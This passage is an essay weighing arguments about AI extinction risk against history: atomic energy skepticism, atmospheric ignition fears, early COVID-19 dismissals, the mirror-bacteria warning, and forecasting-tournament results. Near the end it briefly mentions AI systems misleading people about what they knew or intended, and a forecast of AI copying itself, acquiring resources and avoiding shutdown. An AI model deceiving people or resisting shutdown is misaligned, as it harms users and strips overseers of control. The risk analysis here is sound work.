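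His most famous remark was therefore a sound objection to one method. Other remarks by physicists were closer to the implausibility objection. Rutherford once told a worried friend that he slept soundly, because if atoms could disintegrate on a large scale, it should have happened long ago on such an old planet. Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate who led the California Institute of Technology, was convinced that the creator had made the world foolproof and that people were powerless to do it any "titanic physical damage". He also had data showing that only the heaviest elements would release energy by splitting, and that they make up less than 1% of all matter. But as Badash and colleagues point out, 1% of the Earth's crust is a lot of material.

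Millikan's belief in a foolproof world fails the consistency test badly. Rutherford's beliefs are less clear. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford expected a terrible weapon and played down atomic energy to postpone it. Around 1930, Rutherford told a senior British defence official that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. If Jenkin is right, the best-known dismissal of atomic energy was partly meant to mislead.

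### Eighty doublings

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany soon after Hitler took power, read about the speech in London. His objection, according to The New York Review of Books, was that even Rutherford could not know what somebody else might invent. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls stopping for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed the street, he realised that if a neutron could split the nucleus of some element, and each split released two more neutrons, a large enough lump of that element could sustain a chain reaction. (Stuart Russell says this happened within a day of Rutherford's speech. Szilard gives no exact date.)

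This avoided Rutherford's difficulty. A nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge, but it does not repel neutrons, which have no charge and which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. A chain reaction would also produce its own neutrons, so nobody would have to keep firing them at the nuclei.

If each splitting causes two more, the number doubles at every step. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded reminiscences, a physicist who heard the idea from Szilard counts a thousand splittings after ten steps and a million after twenty. After eighty steps the number is:

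2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

That is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Physicists later found that a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electron volts when it splits, while even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few. (An electron volt is a tiny unit of energy.) Splitting half a kilogram of uranium would therefore release about as much energy as nine thousand tons of TNT. In June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation that a large enough mass would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

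None of the premises sounds dramatic. A neutron can split a nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and enough of those neutrons hit other nuclei. The result depends mainly on how many more splits each split causes on average. If the number is 0.9, a thousand splits die away to almost nothing after eighty steps. If it is 1.1, they grow to about two million, and if it is 2, every atom in the lump will soon have split. Physicists had to measure this number, because they could not infer whether it was above or below 1 from the thought that a bomb would be too terrible to be real.

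Szilard searched for five years without finding a suitable element. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck "with such fantastic ideas in England". Szilard patented the chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and knew what a chain reaction would mean. In 1938 he tested indium, which did not work either. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

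A skeptic in 1935 who told Szilard that one of his premises must be false, without knowing which, would have been right, because beryllium cannot sustain a chain reaction. The skeptic would have been wrong only to conclude that nothing else could. Similarly, someone may be right that every current argument for AI extinction contains a mistake and still have little reason to think that AI is safe.

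### What a reasonable person should have believed

People had good reason to doubt atomic energy in 1933. They had been expecting it since 1900, when an American chemist wondered whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles, and nobody had come close to producing it. But physicists could calculate from the masses of atoms that the energy was there, and they had hardly begun to test what the newly discovered neutron did to each element. It would have been reasonable to give an atomic bomb a few per cent chance within a generation, but not one in a million, because that required confidence about dozens of reactions that no one had tried.

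Experts disagreed throughout the 1930s about whether people could ever use nuclear energy. A newspaper reported in 1934 that Albert Einstein thought efforts to release it were fruitless, and in 1936 Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, said that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. But when the Soviet physicist Lev Landau was asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said the problem would be solved if anyone found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons.

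Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that reaction in Berlin in December 1938, the month Szilard gave up. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected barium, an element about half as heavy. Two of their colleagues worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and called the process fission. When Robert Oppenheimer heard the news at Berkeley, he offered a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

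Szilard, by then in New York, had reached the same conclusion and wanted physicists to keep it secret from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to speak to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi pressed him, and Fermi put the chance at 10%. Rabi had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933, but now he replied that 10% "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

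This exchange is popular with people who worry about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that warns of extinction, asks what physical argument Fermi could have had for calling the possibility remote, and suggests that the idea simply felt crazy to him. The page also rejects some readers' defence that Fermi could have reasoned that the Earth had never exploded. Rutherford had reasoned that way, and so did Otto Frisch, one of the two physicists who had explained fission. Frisch thought that if a chain reaction were possible, uranium deposits would not still exist. The argument is respectable, but as the page replies, engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not.

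Fermi's 10% was probably too low, even given what he knew that day. Heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the fragments of a split uranium nucleus have excess neutrons. Szilard saw this at once and Oppenheimer within minutes. Still, 10% is very different from a dismissal, and Fermi immediately set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. He and Szilard mostly disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for the worst.

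The experiments soon raised the estimate. By April, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 neutrons. Suppose Fermi had reached his 10% by multiplying a 20% chance that fission released enough neutrons by a 50% chance that somebody could then make a chain reaction work. Finding the neutrons would have raised his estimate to 50%. That month, the British physicist George Thomson gave fission an even chance of becoming a power source, though he thought a bomb much less likely.

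A bomb seemed to need uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. On 16 April 1939 Bohr said that separating enough of it would take the entire efforts of a country. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of it, not the tons estimated earlier. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. Anyone who knew these results should have thought a bomb more likely than not, because the remaining problems were mostly engineering.

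In 1945, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, still didn't believe the atomic bomb would work. Harry Truman remembered him saying, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had once run the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, but his expertise was in chemical explosives, which were the wrong reference class for an atomic bomb. On 16 July 1945, about 13½ pounds of plutonium exploded in a test in New Mexico. In a report reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the project's commander called the test successful beyond anyone's most optimistic expectations.

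### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Scientists had also imagined an atomic reaction that could destroy the whole Earth. In 1903 Rutherford's colleague Frederick Soddy called the planet a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. Rutherford joked the same year that a wave of disintegration might turn it into helium. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston considered whether a reaction could detonate all the water on Earth, and decided the chance was too remote to take seriously.

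The question became practical in 1942, when Edward Teller, a physicist working on the bomb, suggested that the bomb's heat might set off a runaway reaction in the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior colleague.

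Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, headed the project's theoretical division. He later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Further calculations supported his view, and in 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin summarised the case in a secret report.

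They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the air with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The losses were always larger, even on extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses. The one "disquieting feature" was that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures, according to a passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* No bomb then under consideration could produce those temperatures. A much bigger bomb might, but then the air would lose energy in another way that would make a chain reaction impossible, according to the passage in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

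In this case, the people who found extinction absurd were right. Yet even after the calculation, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when he saw the first test. He describes this in a passage quoted on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data.

Bethe's attitude is a good model for a skeptic. He disbelieved the idea immediately, yet Bethe (1946) calls public concern about a chain reaction in the air or the sea "very well taken" and says that physicists must examine it in great detail. A few physicists could do the work without delaying the project.

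Cegłowski opens his talk on Idle Words with this story. He says the physicists could trust their answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. Later he compares the present understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. Alchemists were careful experimenters, but they lacked the instruments and concepts to know what they were dealing with. He implies that nobody can now predict what a superintelligence would do.

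If he is right about that, people who are sure that AI will kill everyone are overconfident, and people who are sure that it won't are at least as overconfident. The physicists dismissed atmospheric ignition because they had a calculation in which the losses always exceeded the gains. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI that could bring a 5% or 10% estimate down to nearly zero. Cegłowski himself says we would have to tell the alchemists that two handfuls of a certain metal can blow up a city, and that modern physics would sound to them like mysticism. An alchemist who rejected whatever sounded absurd would have rejected this true statement about plutonium.

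A skeptic can answer that the alchemists' ignorance also kept them safe, because they had no chance of making plutonium. Worrying about atomic bombs in 1700 would have been a waste of time. This is a fair reason to expect a technical plateau, but it was more persuasive in 2016 than it is now. Companies have since built AI systems that do work which recently required skilled people, without a settled theory of how those systems work. If people can make powerful AI by trial and error, the lack of theory is a reason to worry more, because they may build something dangerous before they can predict what it will do.

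Cegłowski also warns against letting an exotic danger distract from an obvious one. He says it would have been foolish for the bomb's designers to think only about igniting the atmosphere and forget that they were making nuclear weapons. But the designers could consider both dangers, and people who study AI can also consider both the exotic and the obvious ones.

### Survivors of a nuclear war

The skeptic's best reply is that Szilard was right about a weapon that could destroy a city, not one that could destroy humanity. Many people did claim that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity. The historian Kuznick recounts that on Truman's first full day as president, an adviser told him the new explosive could "destroy the whole world". Scientists at Los Alamos estimated in 1945 that between 10 and 100 hydrogen bombs of a type they had in mind might poison the atmosphere with radioactivity, according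 to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take*. Humanity has since survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, but no country has fought a war in which both sides used them, so that survival is weak evidence about what such a war would do.

The most serious threat to people far from the explosions is nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail. In 2022 the climate scientists Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in the journal Nature Food that more than two billion people could die, mostly from starvation, after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

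Those figures may be too high. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling. Even under the worst estimate, about three billion people would survive. Luke Oman, who had worked with Robock on an earlier model of a full-scale war, told an interviewer in 2012 that the chance of nobody surviving was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The research organisation RAND also considers extinction from nuclear war very unlikely.

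Skeptics who thought an atomic bomb impossible were wrong, but those who doubted that nuclear weapons would kill everyone have been right so far. Proponents of the AI extinction argument therefore can't fairly count Szilard's success as evidence for predictions of extinction. Nobody would survive to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true, which explains why the historical evidence is missing but doesn't make up for its absence.

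### How much one success should count

The bomb is still strong evidence against giving absurd-sounding technologies a tiny probability, even though proponents of the AI extinction argument chose it because it came true. Suppose they had a thousand equally absurd predictions to choose from. A skeptic in 1933 who gave each of them a one-in-a-million chance would have put the chance of even one coming true at about 0.1%. A skeptic who gave each of them a 1% chance would have expected about ten to come true, so the bomb is not evidence against that estimate.

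The consistency test is therefore strongest against people who reject the first premise of the AI extinction argument because extremely powerful AI sounds like science fiction. Atomic bombs sounded like science fiction too, and Szilard had read about them in a novel the year before he thought of the chain reaction. The test is much weaker against someone who accepts that premise but doubts the second, that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity. A bomb has no goals and explodes only if people build it and set it off, so eighty years of living with bombs provide little evidence about what a machine with its own goals would do.

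## Engineered pandemics: an unprecedented danger that scientists accepted

Pandemics are a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are, in that a germ keeps copying itself after people have lost control of it, while a bomb explodes only once. Natural pandemics have happened many times, so anyone who dismisses the possibility of a new one is ignoring the historical record, but nobody has ever seen a pandemic caused by a deliberately designed organism. People who worry about one therefore have to rely on an argument about how it would work.

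### The flu comparison of early 2020

On 25 January 2020, medical correspondents on ABC and NBC ranked the new coronavirus below flu, according to The Dispatch. The next day, Vox ran a headline saying that the United States had five confirmed cases and that experts saw no cause for alarm. On 28 January, BuzzFeed ran one telling readers to worry about the flu instead. *Wrong From the Start* (2021), an attack on the press by the conservative site PJ Media, includes both headlines.

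Specialists made the same mistake. STAT's *As the coronavirus swept over China, some experts were in denial* (2020) attributes part of the time lost in January and February to "magical thinking" among some of the most seasoned infectious disease experts. On 17 February, Anthony Fauci, the best-known infectious disease official in the United States, told USA Today that the danger there was "minuscule", a word the paper used in its headline. Tribune Chronicle's *As Trump played down virus health experts' alarm grew* (2020) reports a qualification the headline omitted: Fauci had also said that if testing in five cities showed the virus had slipped in unnoticed, "we've got a problem".

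By then there was plenty of evidence. Chinese officials had confirmed on 20 January that the virus passed from person to person, and three days later they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. KFF Health News reports that the US health secretary had told President Donald Trump by mid-January that the virus could threaten the country. According to Popular Science, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than even a "strenuous" flu, while telling the public that it was no worse than flu. So some of the reassurance was insincere, as Rutherford's may have been.

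People who ranked the virus below flu were comparing how much harm each had done so far. For a spreading disease, the growth rate matters more. On 31 January, researchers in Hong Kong estimated that cases in Wuhan had been doubling about every six days. At that rate, if nobody slows the spread, five cases become about 5,000 in two months and about five million in four.

The record of earlier pandemics was also alarming. Influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. By Laplace's rule, four in 102 years gives about a 5% chance of another in any given year. That was the estimate before news of the Wuhan outbreak, and it was much too low once a new virus was known to be spreading between people. Since 1950, four new respiratory viruses had spread readily between people. The flu strains of 1957, 1968 and 2009 caused pandemics, while health officials stopped SARS in 2003 after about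 8,000 cases. By the same rule, three out of four gives a 67% chance that another such virus would cause a pandemic. This estimate is rough, since four cases are very few and some outbreaks may have died out unnoticed, but it is hard to conclude from this record that there was no cause for alarm.

The American Council on Science and Health's *Truth* defends people who had cited the flu. It says that nobody saw COVID-19 coming, because 100 out of 100 microbiologists asked a year earlier to name the next virus to threaten the globe would have said influenza. Even if that is right, all 100 were expecting a virus to threaten the globe. Flu was also an odd comparison once scientists had identified the new virus. One commenter in the online discussion *What was my mistake evaluating risk in this situation* could not see why anyone would compare it to flu rather than SARS, a much closer relative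 that had killed about one in ten of its known patients.

Fauci later defended the slow response. In the Los Angeles Times' *US health experts underestimated the coronavirus until it was too late* (2020), he says officials lose credibility if they treat every new germ as a national disaster, and asks what people would have done if told to close down the country over "three or four cases". That is a good reason for not closing the country in January, but a much weaker one for not ordering more tests and masks.

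This episode gives little support to the AI extinction argument. People who dismissed COVID-19 would have done better to take the outside view, because past epidemics were frightening. A skeptic who takes the outside view of AI finds no earlier case of the same thing. The episode is still a reason to be wary of one's sense that a danger is overblown, since people who had spent their careers on epidemics felt that way about COVID-19.

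### A warning about bacteria that do not exist

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued that mirror bacteria could cause unprecedented and irreversible harm (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Science). They said that nobody should create these bacteria, which do not exist yet.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. The bacterium would work just as well on its own as an ordinary one, but its molecules would fit badly with those of other living things.

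Evolution could not produce a mirror organism, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. People can't make one yet either. Chemists have made some mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines, but nobody has built even an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports estimates that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away.

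A mirror bacterium might escape the defences that normally stop bacteria, because those defences depend on the shapes of molecules. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by shape, and most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria in soil and water also depend on it. Much of the food around a mirror bacterium would have the wrong handedness, but it might be able to live on nutrients that have none. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the world's forests and oceans.

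Scientists are much surer of some parts of this than others. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that the viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect mirror ones. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence that the bacteria would escape the immune system is weaker. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence for immune escape is not strong at all. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune reactions in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. He expects mirror organisms to be far less of a threat than drug-resistant germs.

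The 38 scientists had no cases of the disease to cite, and their own estimate of the danger was uncertain. They had a mechanism, tests of some of its parts, and no good reason to think it would fail. They published their analysis in a technical report of about 300 pages and asked other scientists to find mistakes in it.

### What happened after the warning

Institutions quickly took the warning seriously. Several American funders said they would not pay for work towards mirror life, and participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research convincingly showed it to be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that creating mirror life could "plausibly" be catastrophic. A month later, in March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific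 Advisory Board wrote in *Mirror Life* that in some scenarios it could threaten humanity, and called for international red lines.

Binding rules have been slower to come. Ireland reports that the British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium on work aimed directly at mirror life, since he thought nobody could object to one. In the summer of 2026, people were still only discussing a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists also disagree about which earlier steps toward mirror life to forbid.

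These endorsements are less independent than they appear. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND, starts from the experts' assessment instead of testing it, and one of the colleagues, Matthew Nicotra, was also among the 38. So were two of the four people who lead the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting recommendations for governments. The WHO's account relies heavily on the Science article. Treating each body as a separate confirmation would therefore count much of the same evidence several times. The endorsements do show that serious institutions will act on a mechanism without waiting for a precedent.

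Kalra and colleagues also give a reason for not waiting that sounds much like MIRI's answer to Cegłowski. They argue that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment, so governments cannot plan to learn from an early failure.

### How the case for AI danger compares

Some of the 38 were arguing against their own work. The synthetic biologist John Glass, who signed the warning, recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an April 2026 MIT Technology Review article, that "everybody" at a 2019 workshop thought making mirror cells was a cool idea. The US National Science Foundation then gave a group of researchers several million dollars to try. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who also signed, as biochemists who had once hoped to help create mirror life and now argue that nobody should.

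By Bayes' rule, how much a signature on a warning should change the odds that the danger is real depends on who signed. Suppose a scientist who had built a career on mirror cells had a 60% chance of signing if the danger were real and a 5% chance if it were not. That signature would multiply the odds by 12. A lifelong campaigner against biotechnology might have a 95% chance of signing if the danger were real and a 50% chance if it were not, so that signature would multiply the odds by only about two.

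The AI debate also has people like this. Hinton helped invent the methods behind current systems and now warns about them. But the heads of several AI companies have said that AI could cause extinction and have kept building it. Skeptics can reasonably give their warnings less weight than a warning from someone who had stopped building it.

Stephen Ornes reports in MIT Technology Review that the suggestion to look into mirror life came from someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also paid for much of the research on AI risk. A skeptic who thinks fear of AI comes from a small circle of like-minded people might object that this fear began close to the same circle. The objection would be serious if no one else had judged the argument, but immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists checked it, and Adamala and colleagues say that most of the group began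 as skeptics. These scientists could follow each step of the argument, which the householder in Cegłowski's story about visitors in robes could not do.

Biologists also understand how immune cells and viruses recognise bacteria, and they can test parts of the argument safely. Fady's organisation offers grants for experiments on how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, none of which require a mirror organism. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a very powerful AI's goals. But they can study an earlier stage of the technology they fear, whereas biologists don't have even a weak mirror bacterium to observe. Ten days after its brief on mirror life, the UN Scientific Advisory Board published another on AI deception, noting that widely used systems had already misled people about what they knew or intended. How far this evidence applies to much stronger systems is part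 of the dispute.

The two groups differ most in what they want people to give up. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous", while mirror bacteria are the reverse. The scientists could therefore ask for a ban on the bacteria without restricting research on the molecules.

A ban with a low cost needs only a small risk to justify it. Suppose that banning mirror bacteria meant losing medicines that would have saved 10,000 lives, which is probably too many, since chemists can make the same molecules in other ways. If a release would kill a billion people, the ban is worth having as long as it removes a risk of more than one in 100,000:

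10,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00001

Suppose that a ban on very powerful AI meant losing cures that would have saved 100 million lives. Even if the danger is the death of all eight billion people now alive, the ban would have to remove a risk of more than 1.25% to save more lives than it lost. The figures are invented, but the difference between them is realistic, because the AI systems people fear most are also the ones they expect to be most useful. People who want to stop AI therefore have to show that the danger is fairly likely, whereas for mirror bacteria it was almost enough that the danger could not be ruled out.

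Someone who supports the ban on mirror bacteria can therefore oppose one on AI without contradiction. But they can't consistently dismiss the danger from AI on the grounds that it is unprecedented, because the danger from mirror bacteria is unprecedented too. Unlike the atomic bomb, mirror bacteria have not proved dangerous, and if the ban holds, they never will. The 38 scientists may therefore be wrong without anyone finding out that their warning was a false alarm.

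### Thorstad's doubts about engineered pandemics

A skeptic can also doubt both dangers without being inconsistent. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in ten from AI, and one in 10,000 from natural pandemics. By his estimates, such a catastrophe is more than 300 times as likely to come from an engineered pandemic as from a natural one.

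One of Ord's main reasons is that biotechnology keeps getting easier to use. In an interview quoted by David Thorstad (2023) in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he says that this could make the pool of people able to do great harm thousands or millions of times larger, until it includes one of the very few who would want to kill everyone. Suppose that one person in 100 million wants to do so. If a thousand people had the means, the chance that at least one of them wanted to would be one in 100,000. If ten million people had the means, it would be nearly 10%.

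Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks Ord's estimate is far too high. He accepts that pandemics can be terrible, but he thinks the reasons people give for expecting bad outbreaks do not come close to supporting a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe. The 10% above illustrates the gap, since it is only the chance that somebody able to attack would want to kill everyone, and wanting to is a long way from succeeding. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will give such people expert help. But even he speaks of an easy way to kill "millions", in a passage quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

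Thorstad also had trouble finding out what the argument was. He asked senior people in effective altruism, including some who work on biosecurity, how an engineered pandemic could end humanity. They told him that the details were too dangerous to share. He suggested that they take the details to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent opinion, and they refused. He also points out that many experts on biological weapons think the risk of extinction this century is quite low.

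His critics reply that he has not shown what most experts think. One reader, who generally admires his work, noted that his evidence in an earlier part of the series came from a group of health researchers at King's College London, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other team. Some of the experts he cites may also mean only that such an attack is very unlikely soon, while Ord's estimate covers a century of progress in biology. The record of natural diseases is also weak evidence of what people could design, because evolution rarely favours a germ that kills all its hosts and so dies with them.

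The secrecy is weak evidence either way, because people with a frightening and correct argument would keep the details to themselves, but people with a weak argument might also say that the details were secret. Thorstad is right not to raise his estimate of the risk based on an argument he has not heard, but he would be wrong to lower it much because the details were withheld.

The warning about mirror life came a year after Thorstad's essay and partly answers his complaint, since anyone can read it. The danger it describes also does not require an attacker who wants to kill everyone, because a laboratory accident might be enough. But Adamala and colleagues do not predict human extinction or give a probability for it. Thorstad could agree with their whole article, support the ban, and still think that Ord's estimate of one in 30 is much too high.

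Thorstad has also argued against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself into superintelligence, so he passes the consistency test. This does not prove him right, since someone who dismissed every warning would pass it too. But Thorstad has the advantage of having examined the arguments and said where they fall short.

Other people take extinction from AI more seriously than extinction from engineered pandemics. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* questions whether biotechnology could cause extinction and proposes moving effort to other threats, including AI. This position is also consistent if the two dangers differ in a relevant way. One possible difference is that an AI could search for survivors, which a virus cannot do.

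## A forecasting tournament: how much the disagreement depends on starting assumptions

Ord's figures of one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics are one philosopher's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for their own figures in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments) and 89 were experts. Some participants found extinction from AI almost unbelievable and others did not, and the institute paid them to try to change each other's minds.

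### Paid to persuade

Participants first made their forecasts alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Each group of superforecasters next merged with a group of experts, and the members discussed the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

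Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The table shows the median answers. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

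| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Measured in percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for nuclear war was about seven times as high, so the gaps were nearly the same in proportion. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how easily anything could wipe out humanity. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of doing so. Ord's figure is more than 300 times as high, although it also covers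 disasters that some people survive but humanity never recovers from.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants later blamed the format, recalling hasty written notes and waits of a week or more for a reply. About half the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI.

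### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group who had more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to give AI more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

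Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, the median estimates had changed little, from 0.10% to 0.12% for the skeptics and from 25% to 20% for the worried group. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to news that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

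Misunderstanding explains little of the gap that remained, because each group could state the other's best arguments well. Unfamiliarity may explain more of the disagreement in other groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. But worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so the survey can't show that reading about it made them worried. The skeptics in the paired study stayed skeptical after reading a good deal.

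The two groups agreed about more than a reader would expect from their headline figures. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Most of the skeptics therefore accepted something close to the first premise of the AI extinction argument and rejected the second.

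The two groups also disagreed about timing. The median worried participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic predicted 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

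Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that people held before thinking about AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been followed by extinctions, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Each group had chosen a reference class, as people do when they compare AI with failed prophecies, and eight weeks of discussion did not show that either group had chosen the wrong one.

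The median skeptic's credence of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and the worried group's starting credence of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. By Bayes' rule, raising the first to the second would take evidence 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and no argument on the forum came close to that.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern among people who had never debated each other. They used AI models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about what is true now.

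### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. For each event, the table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that it will happen, followed by the group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if it does.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens |
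|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

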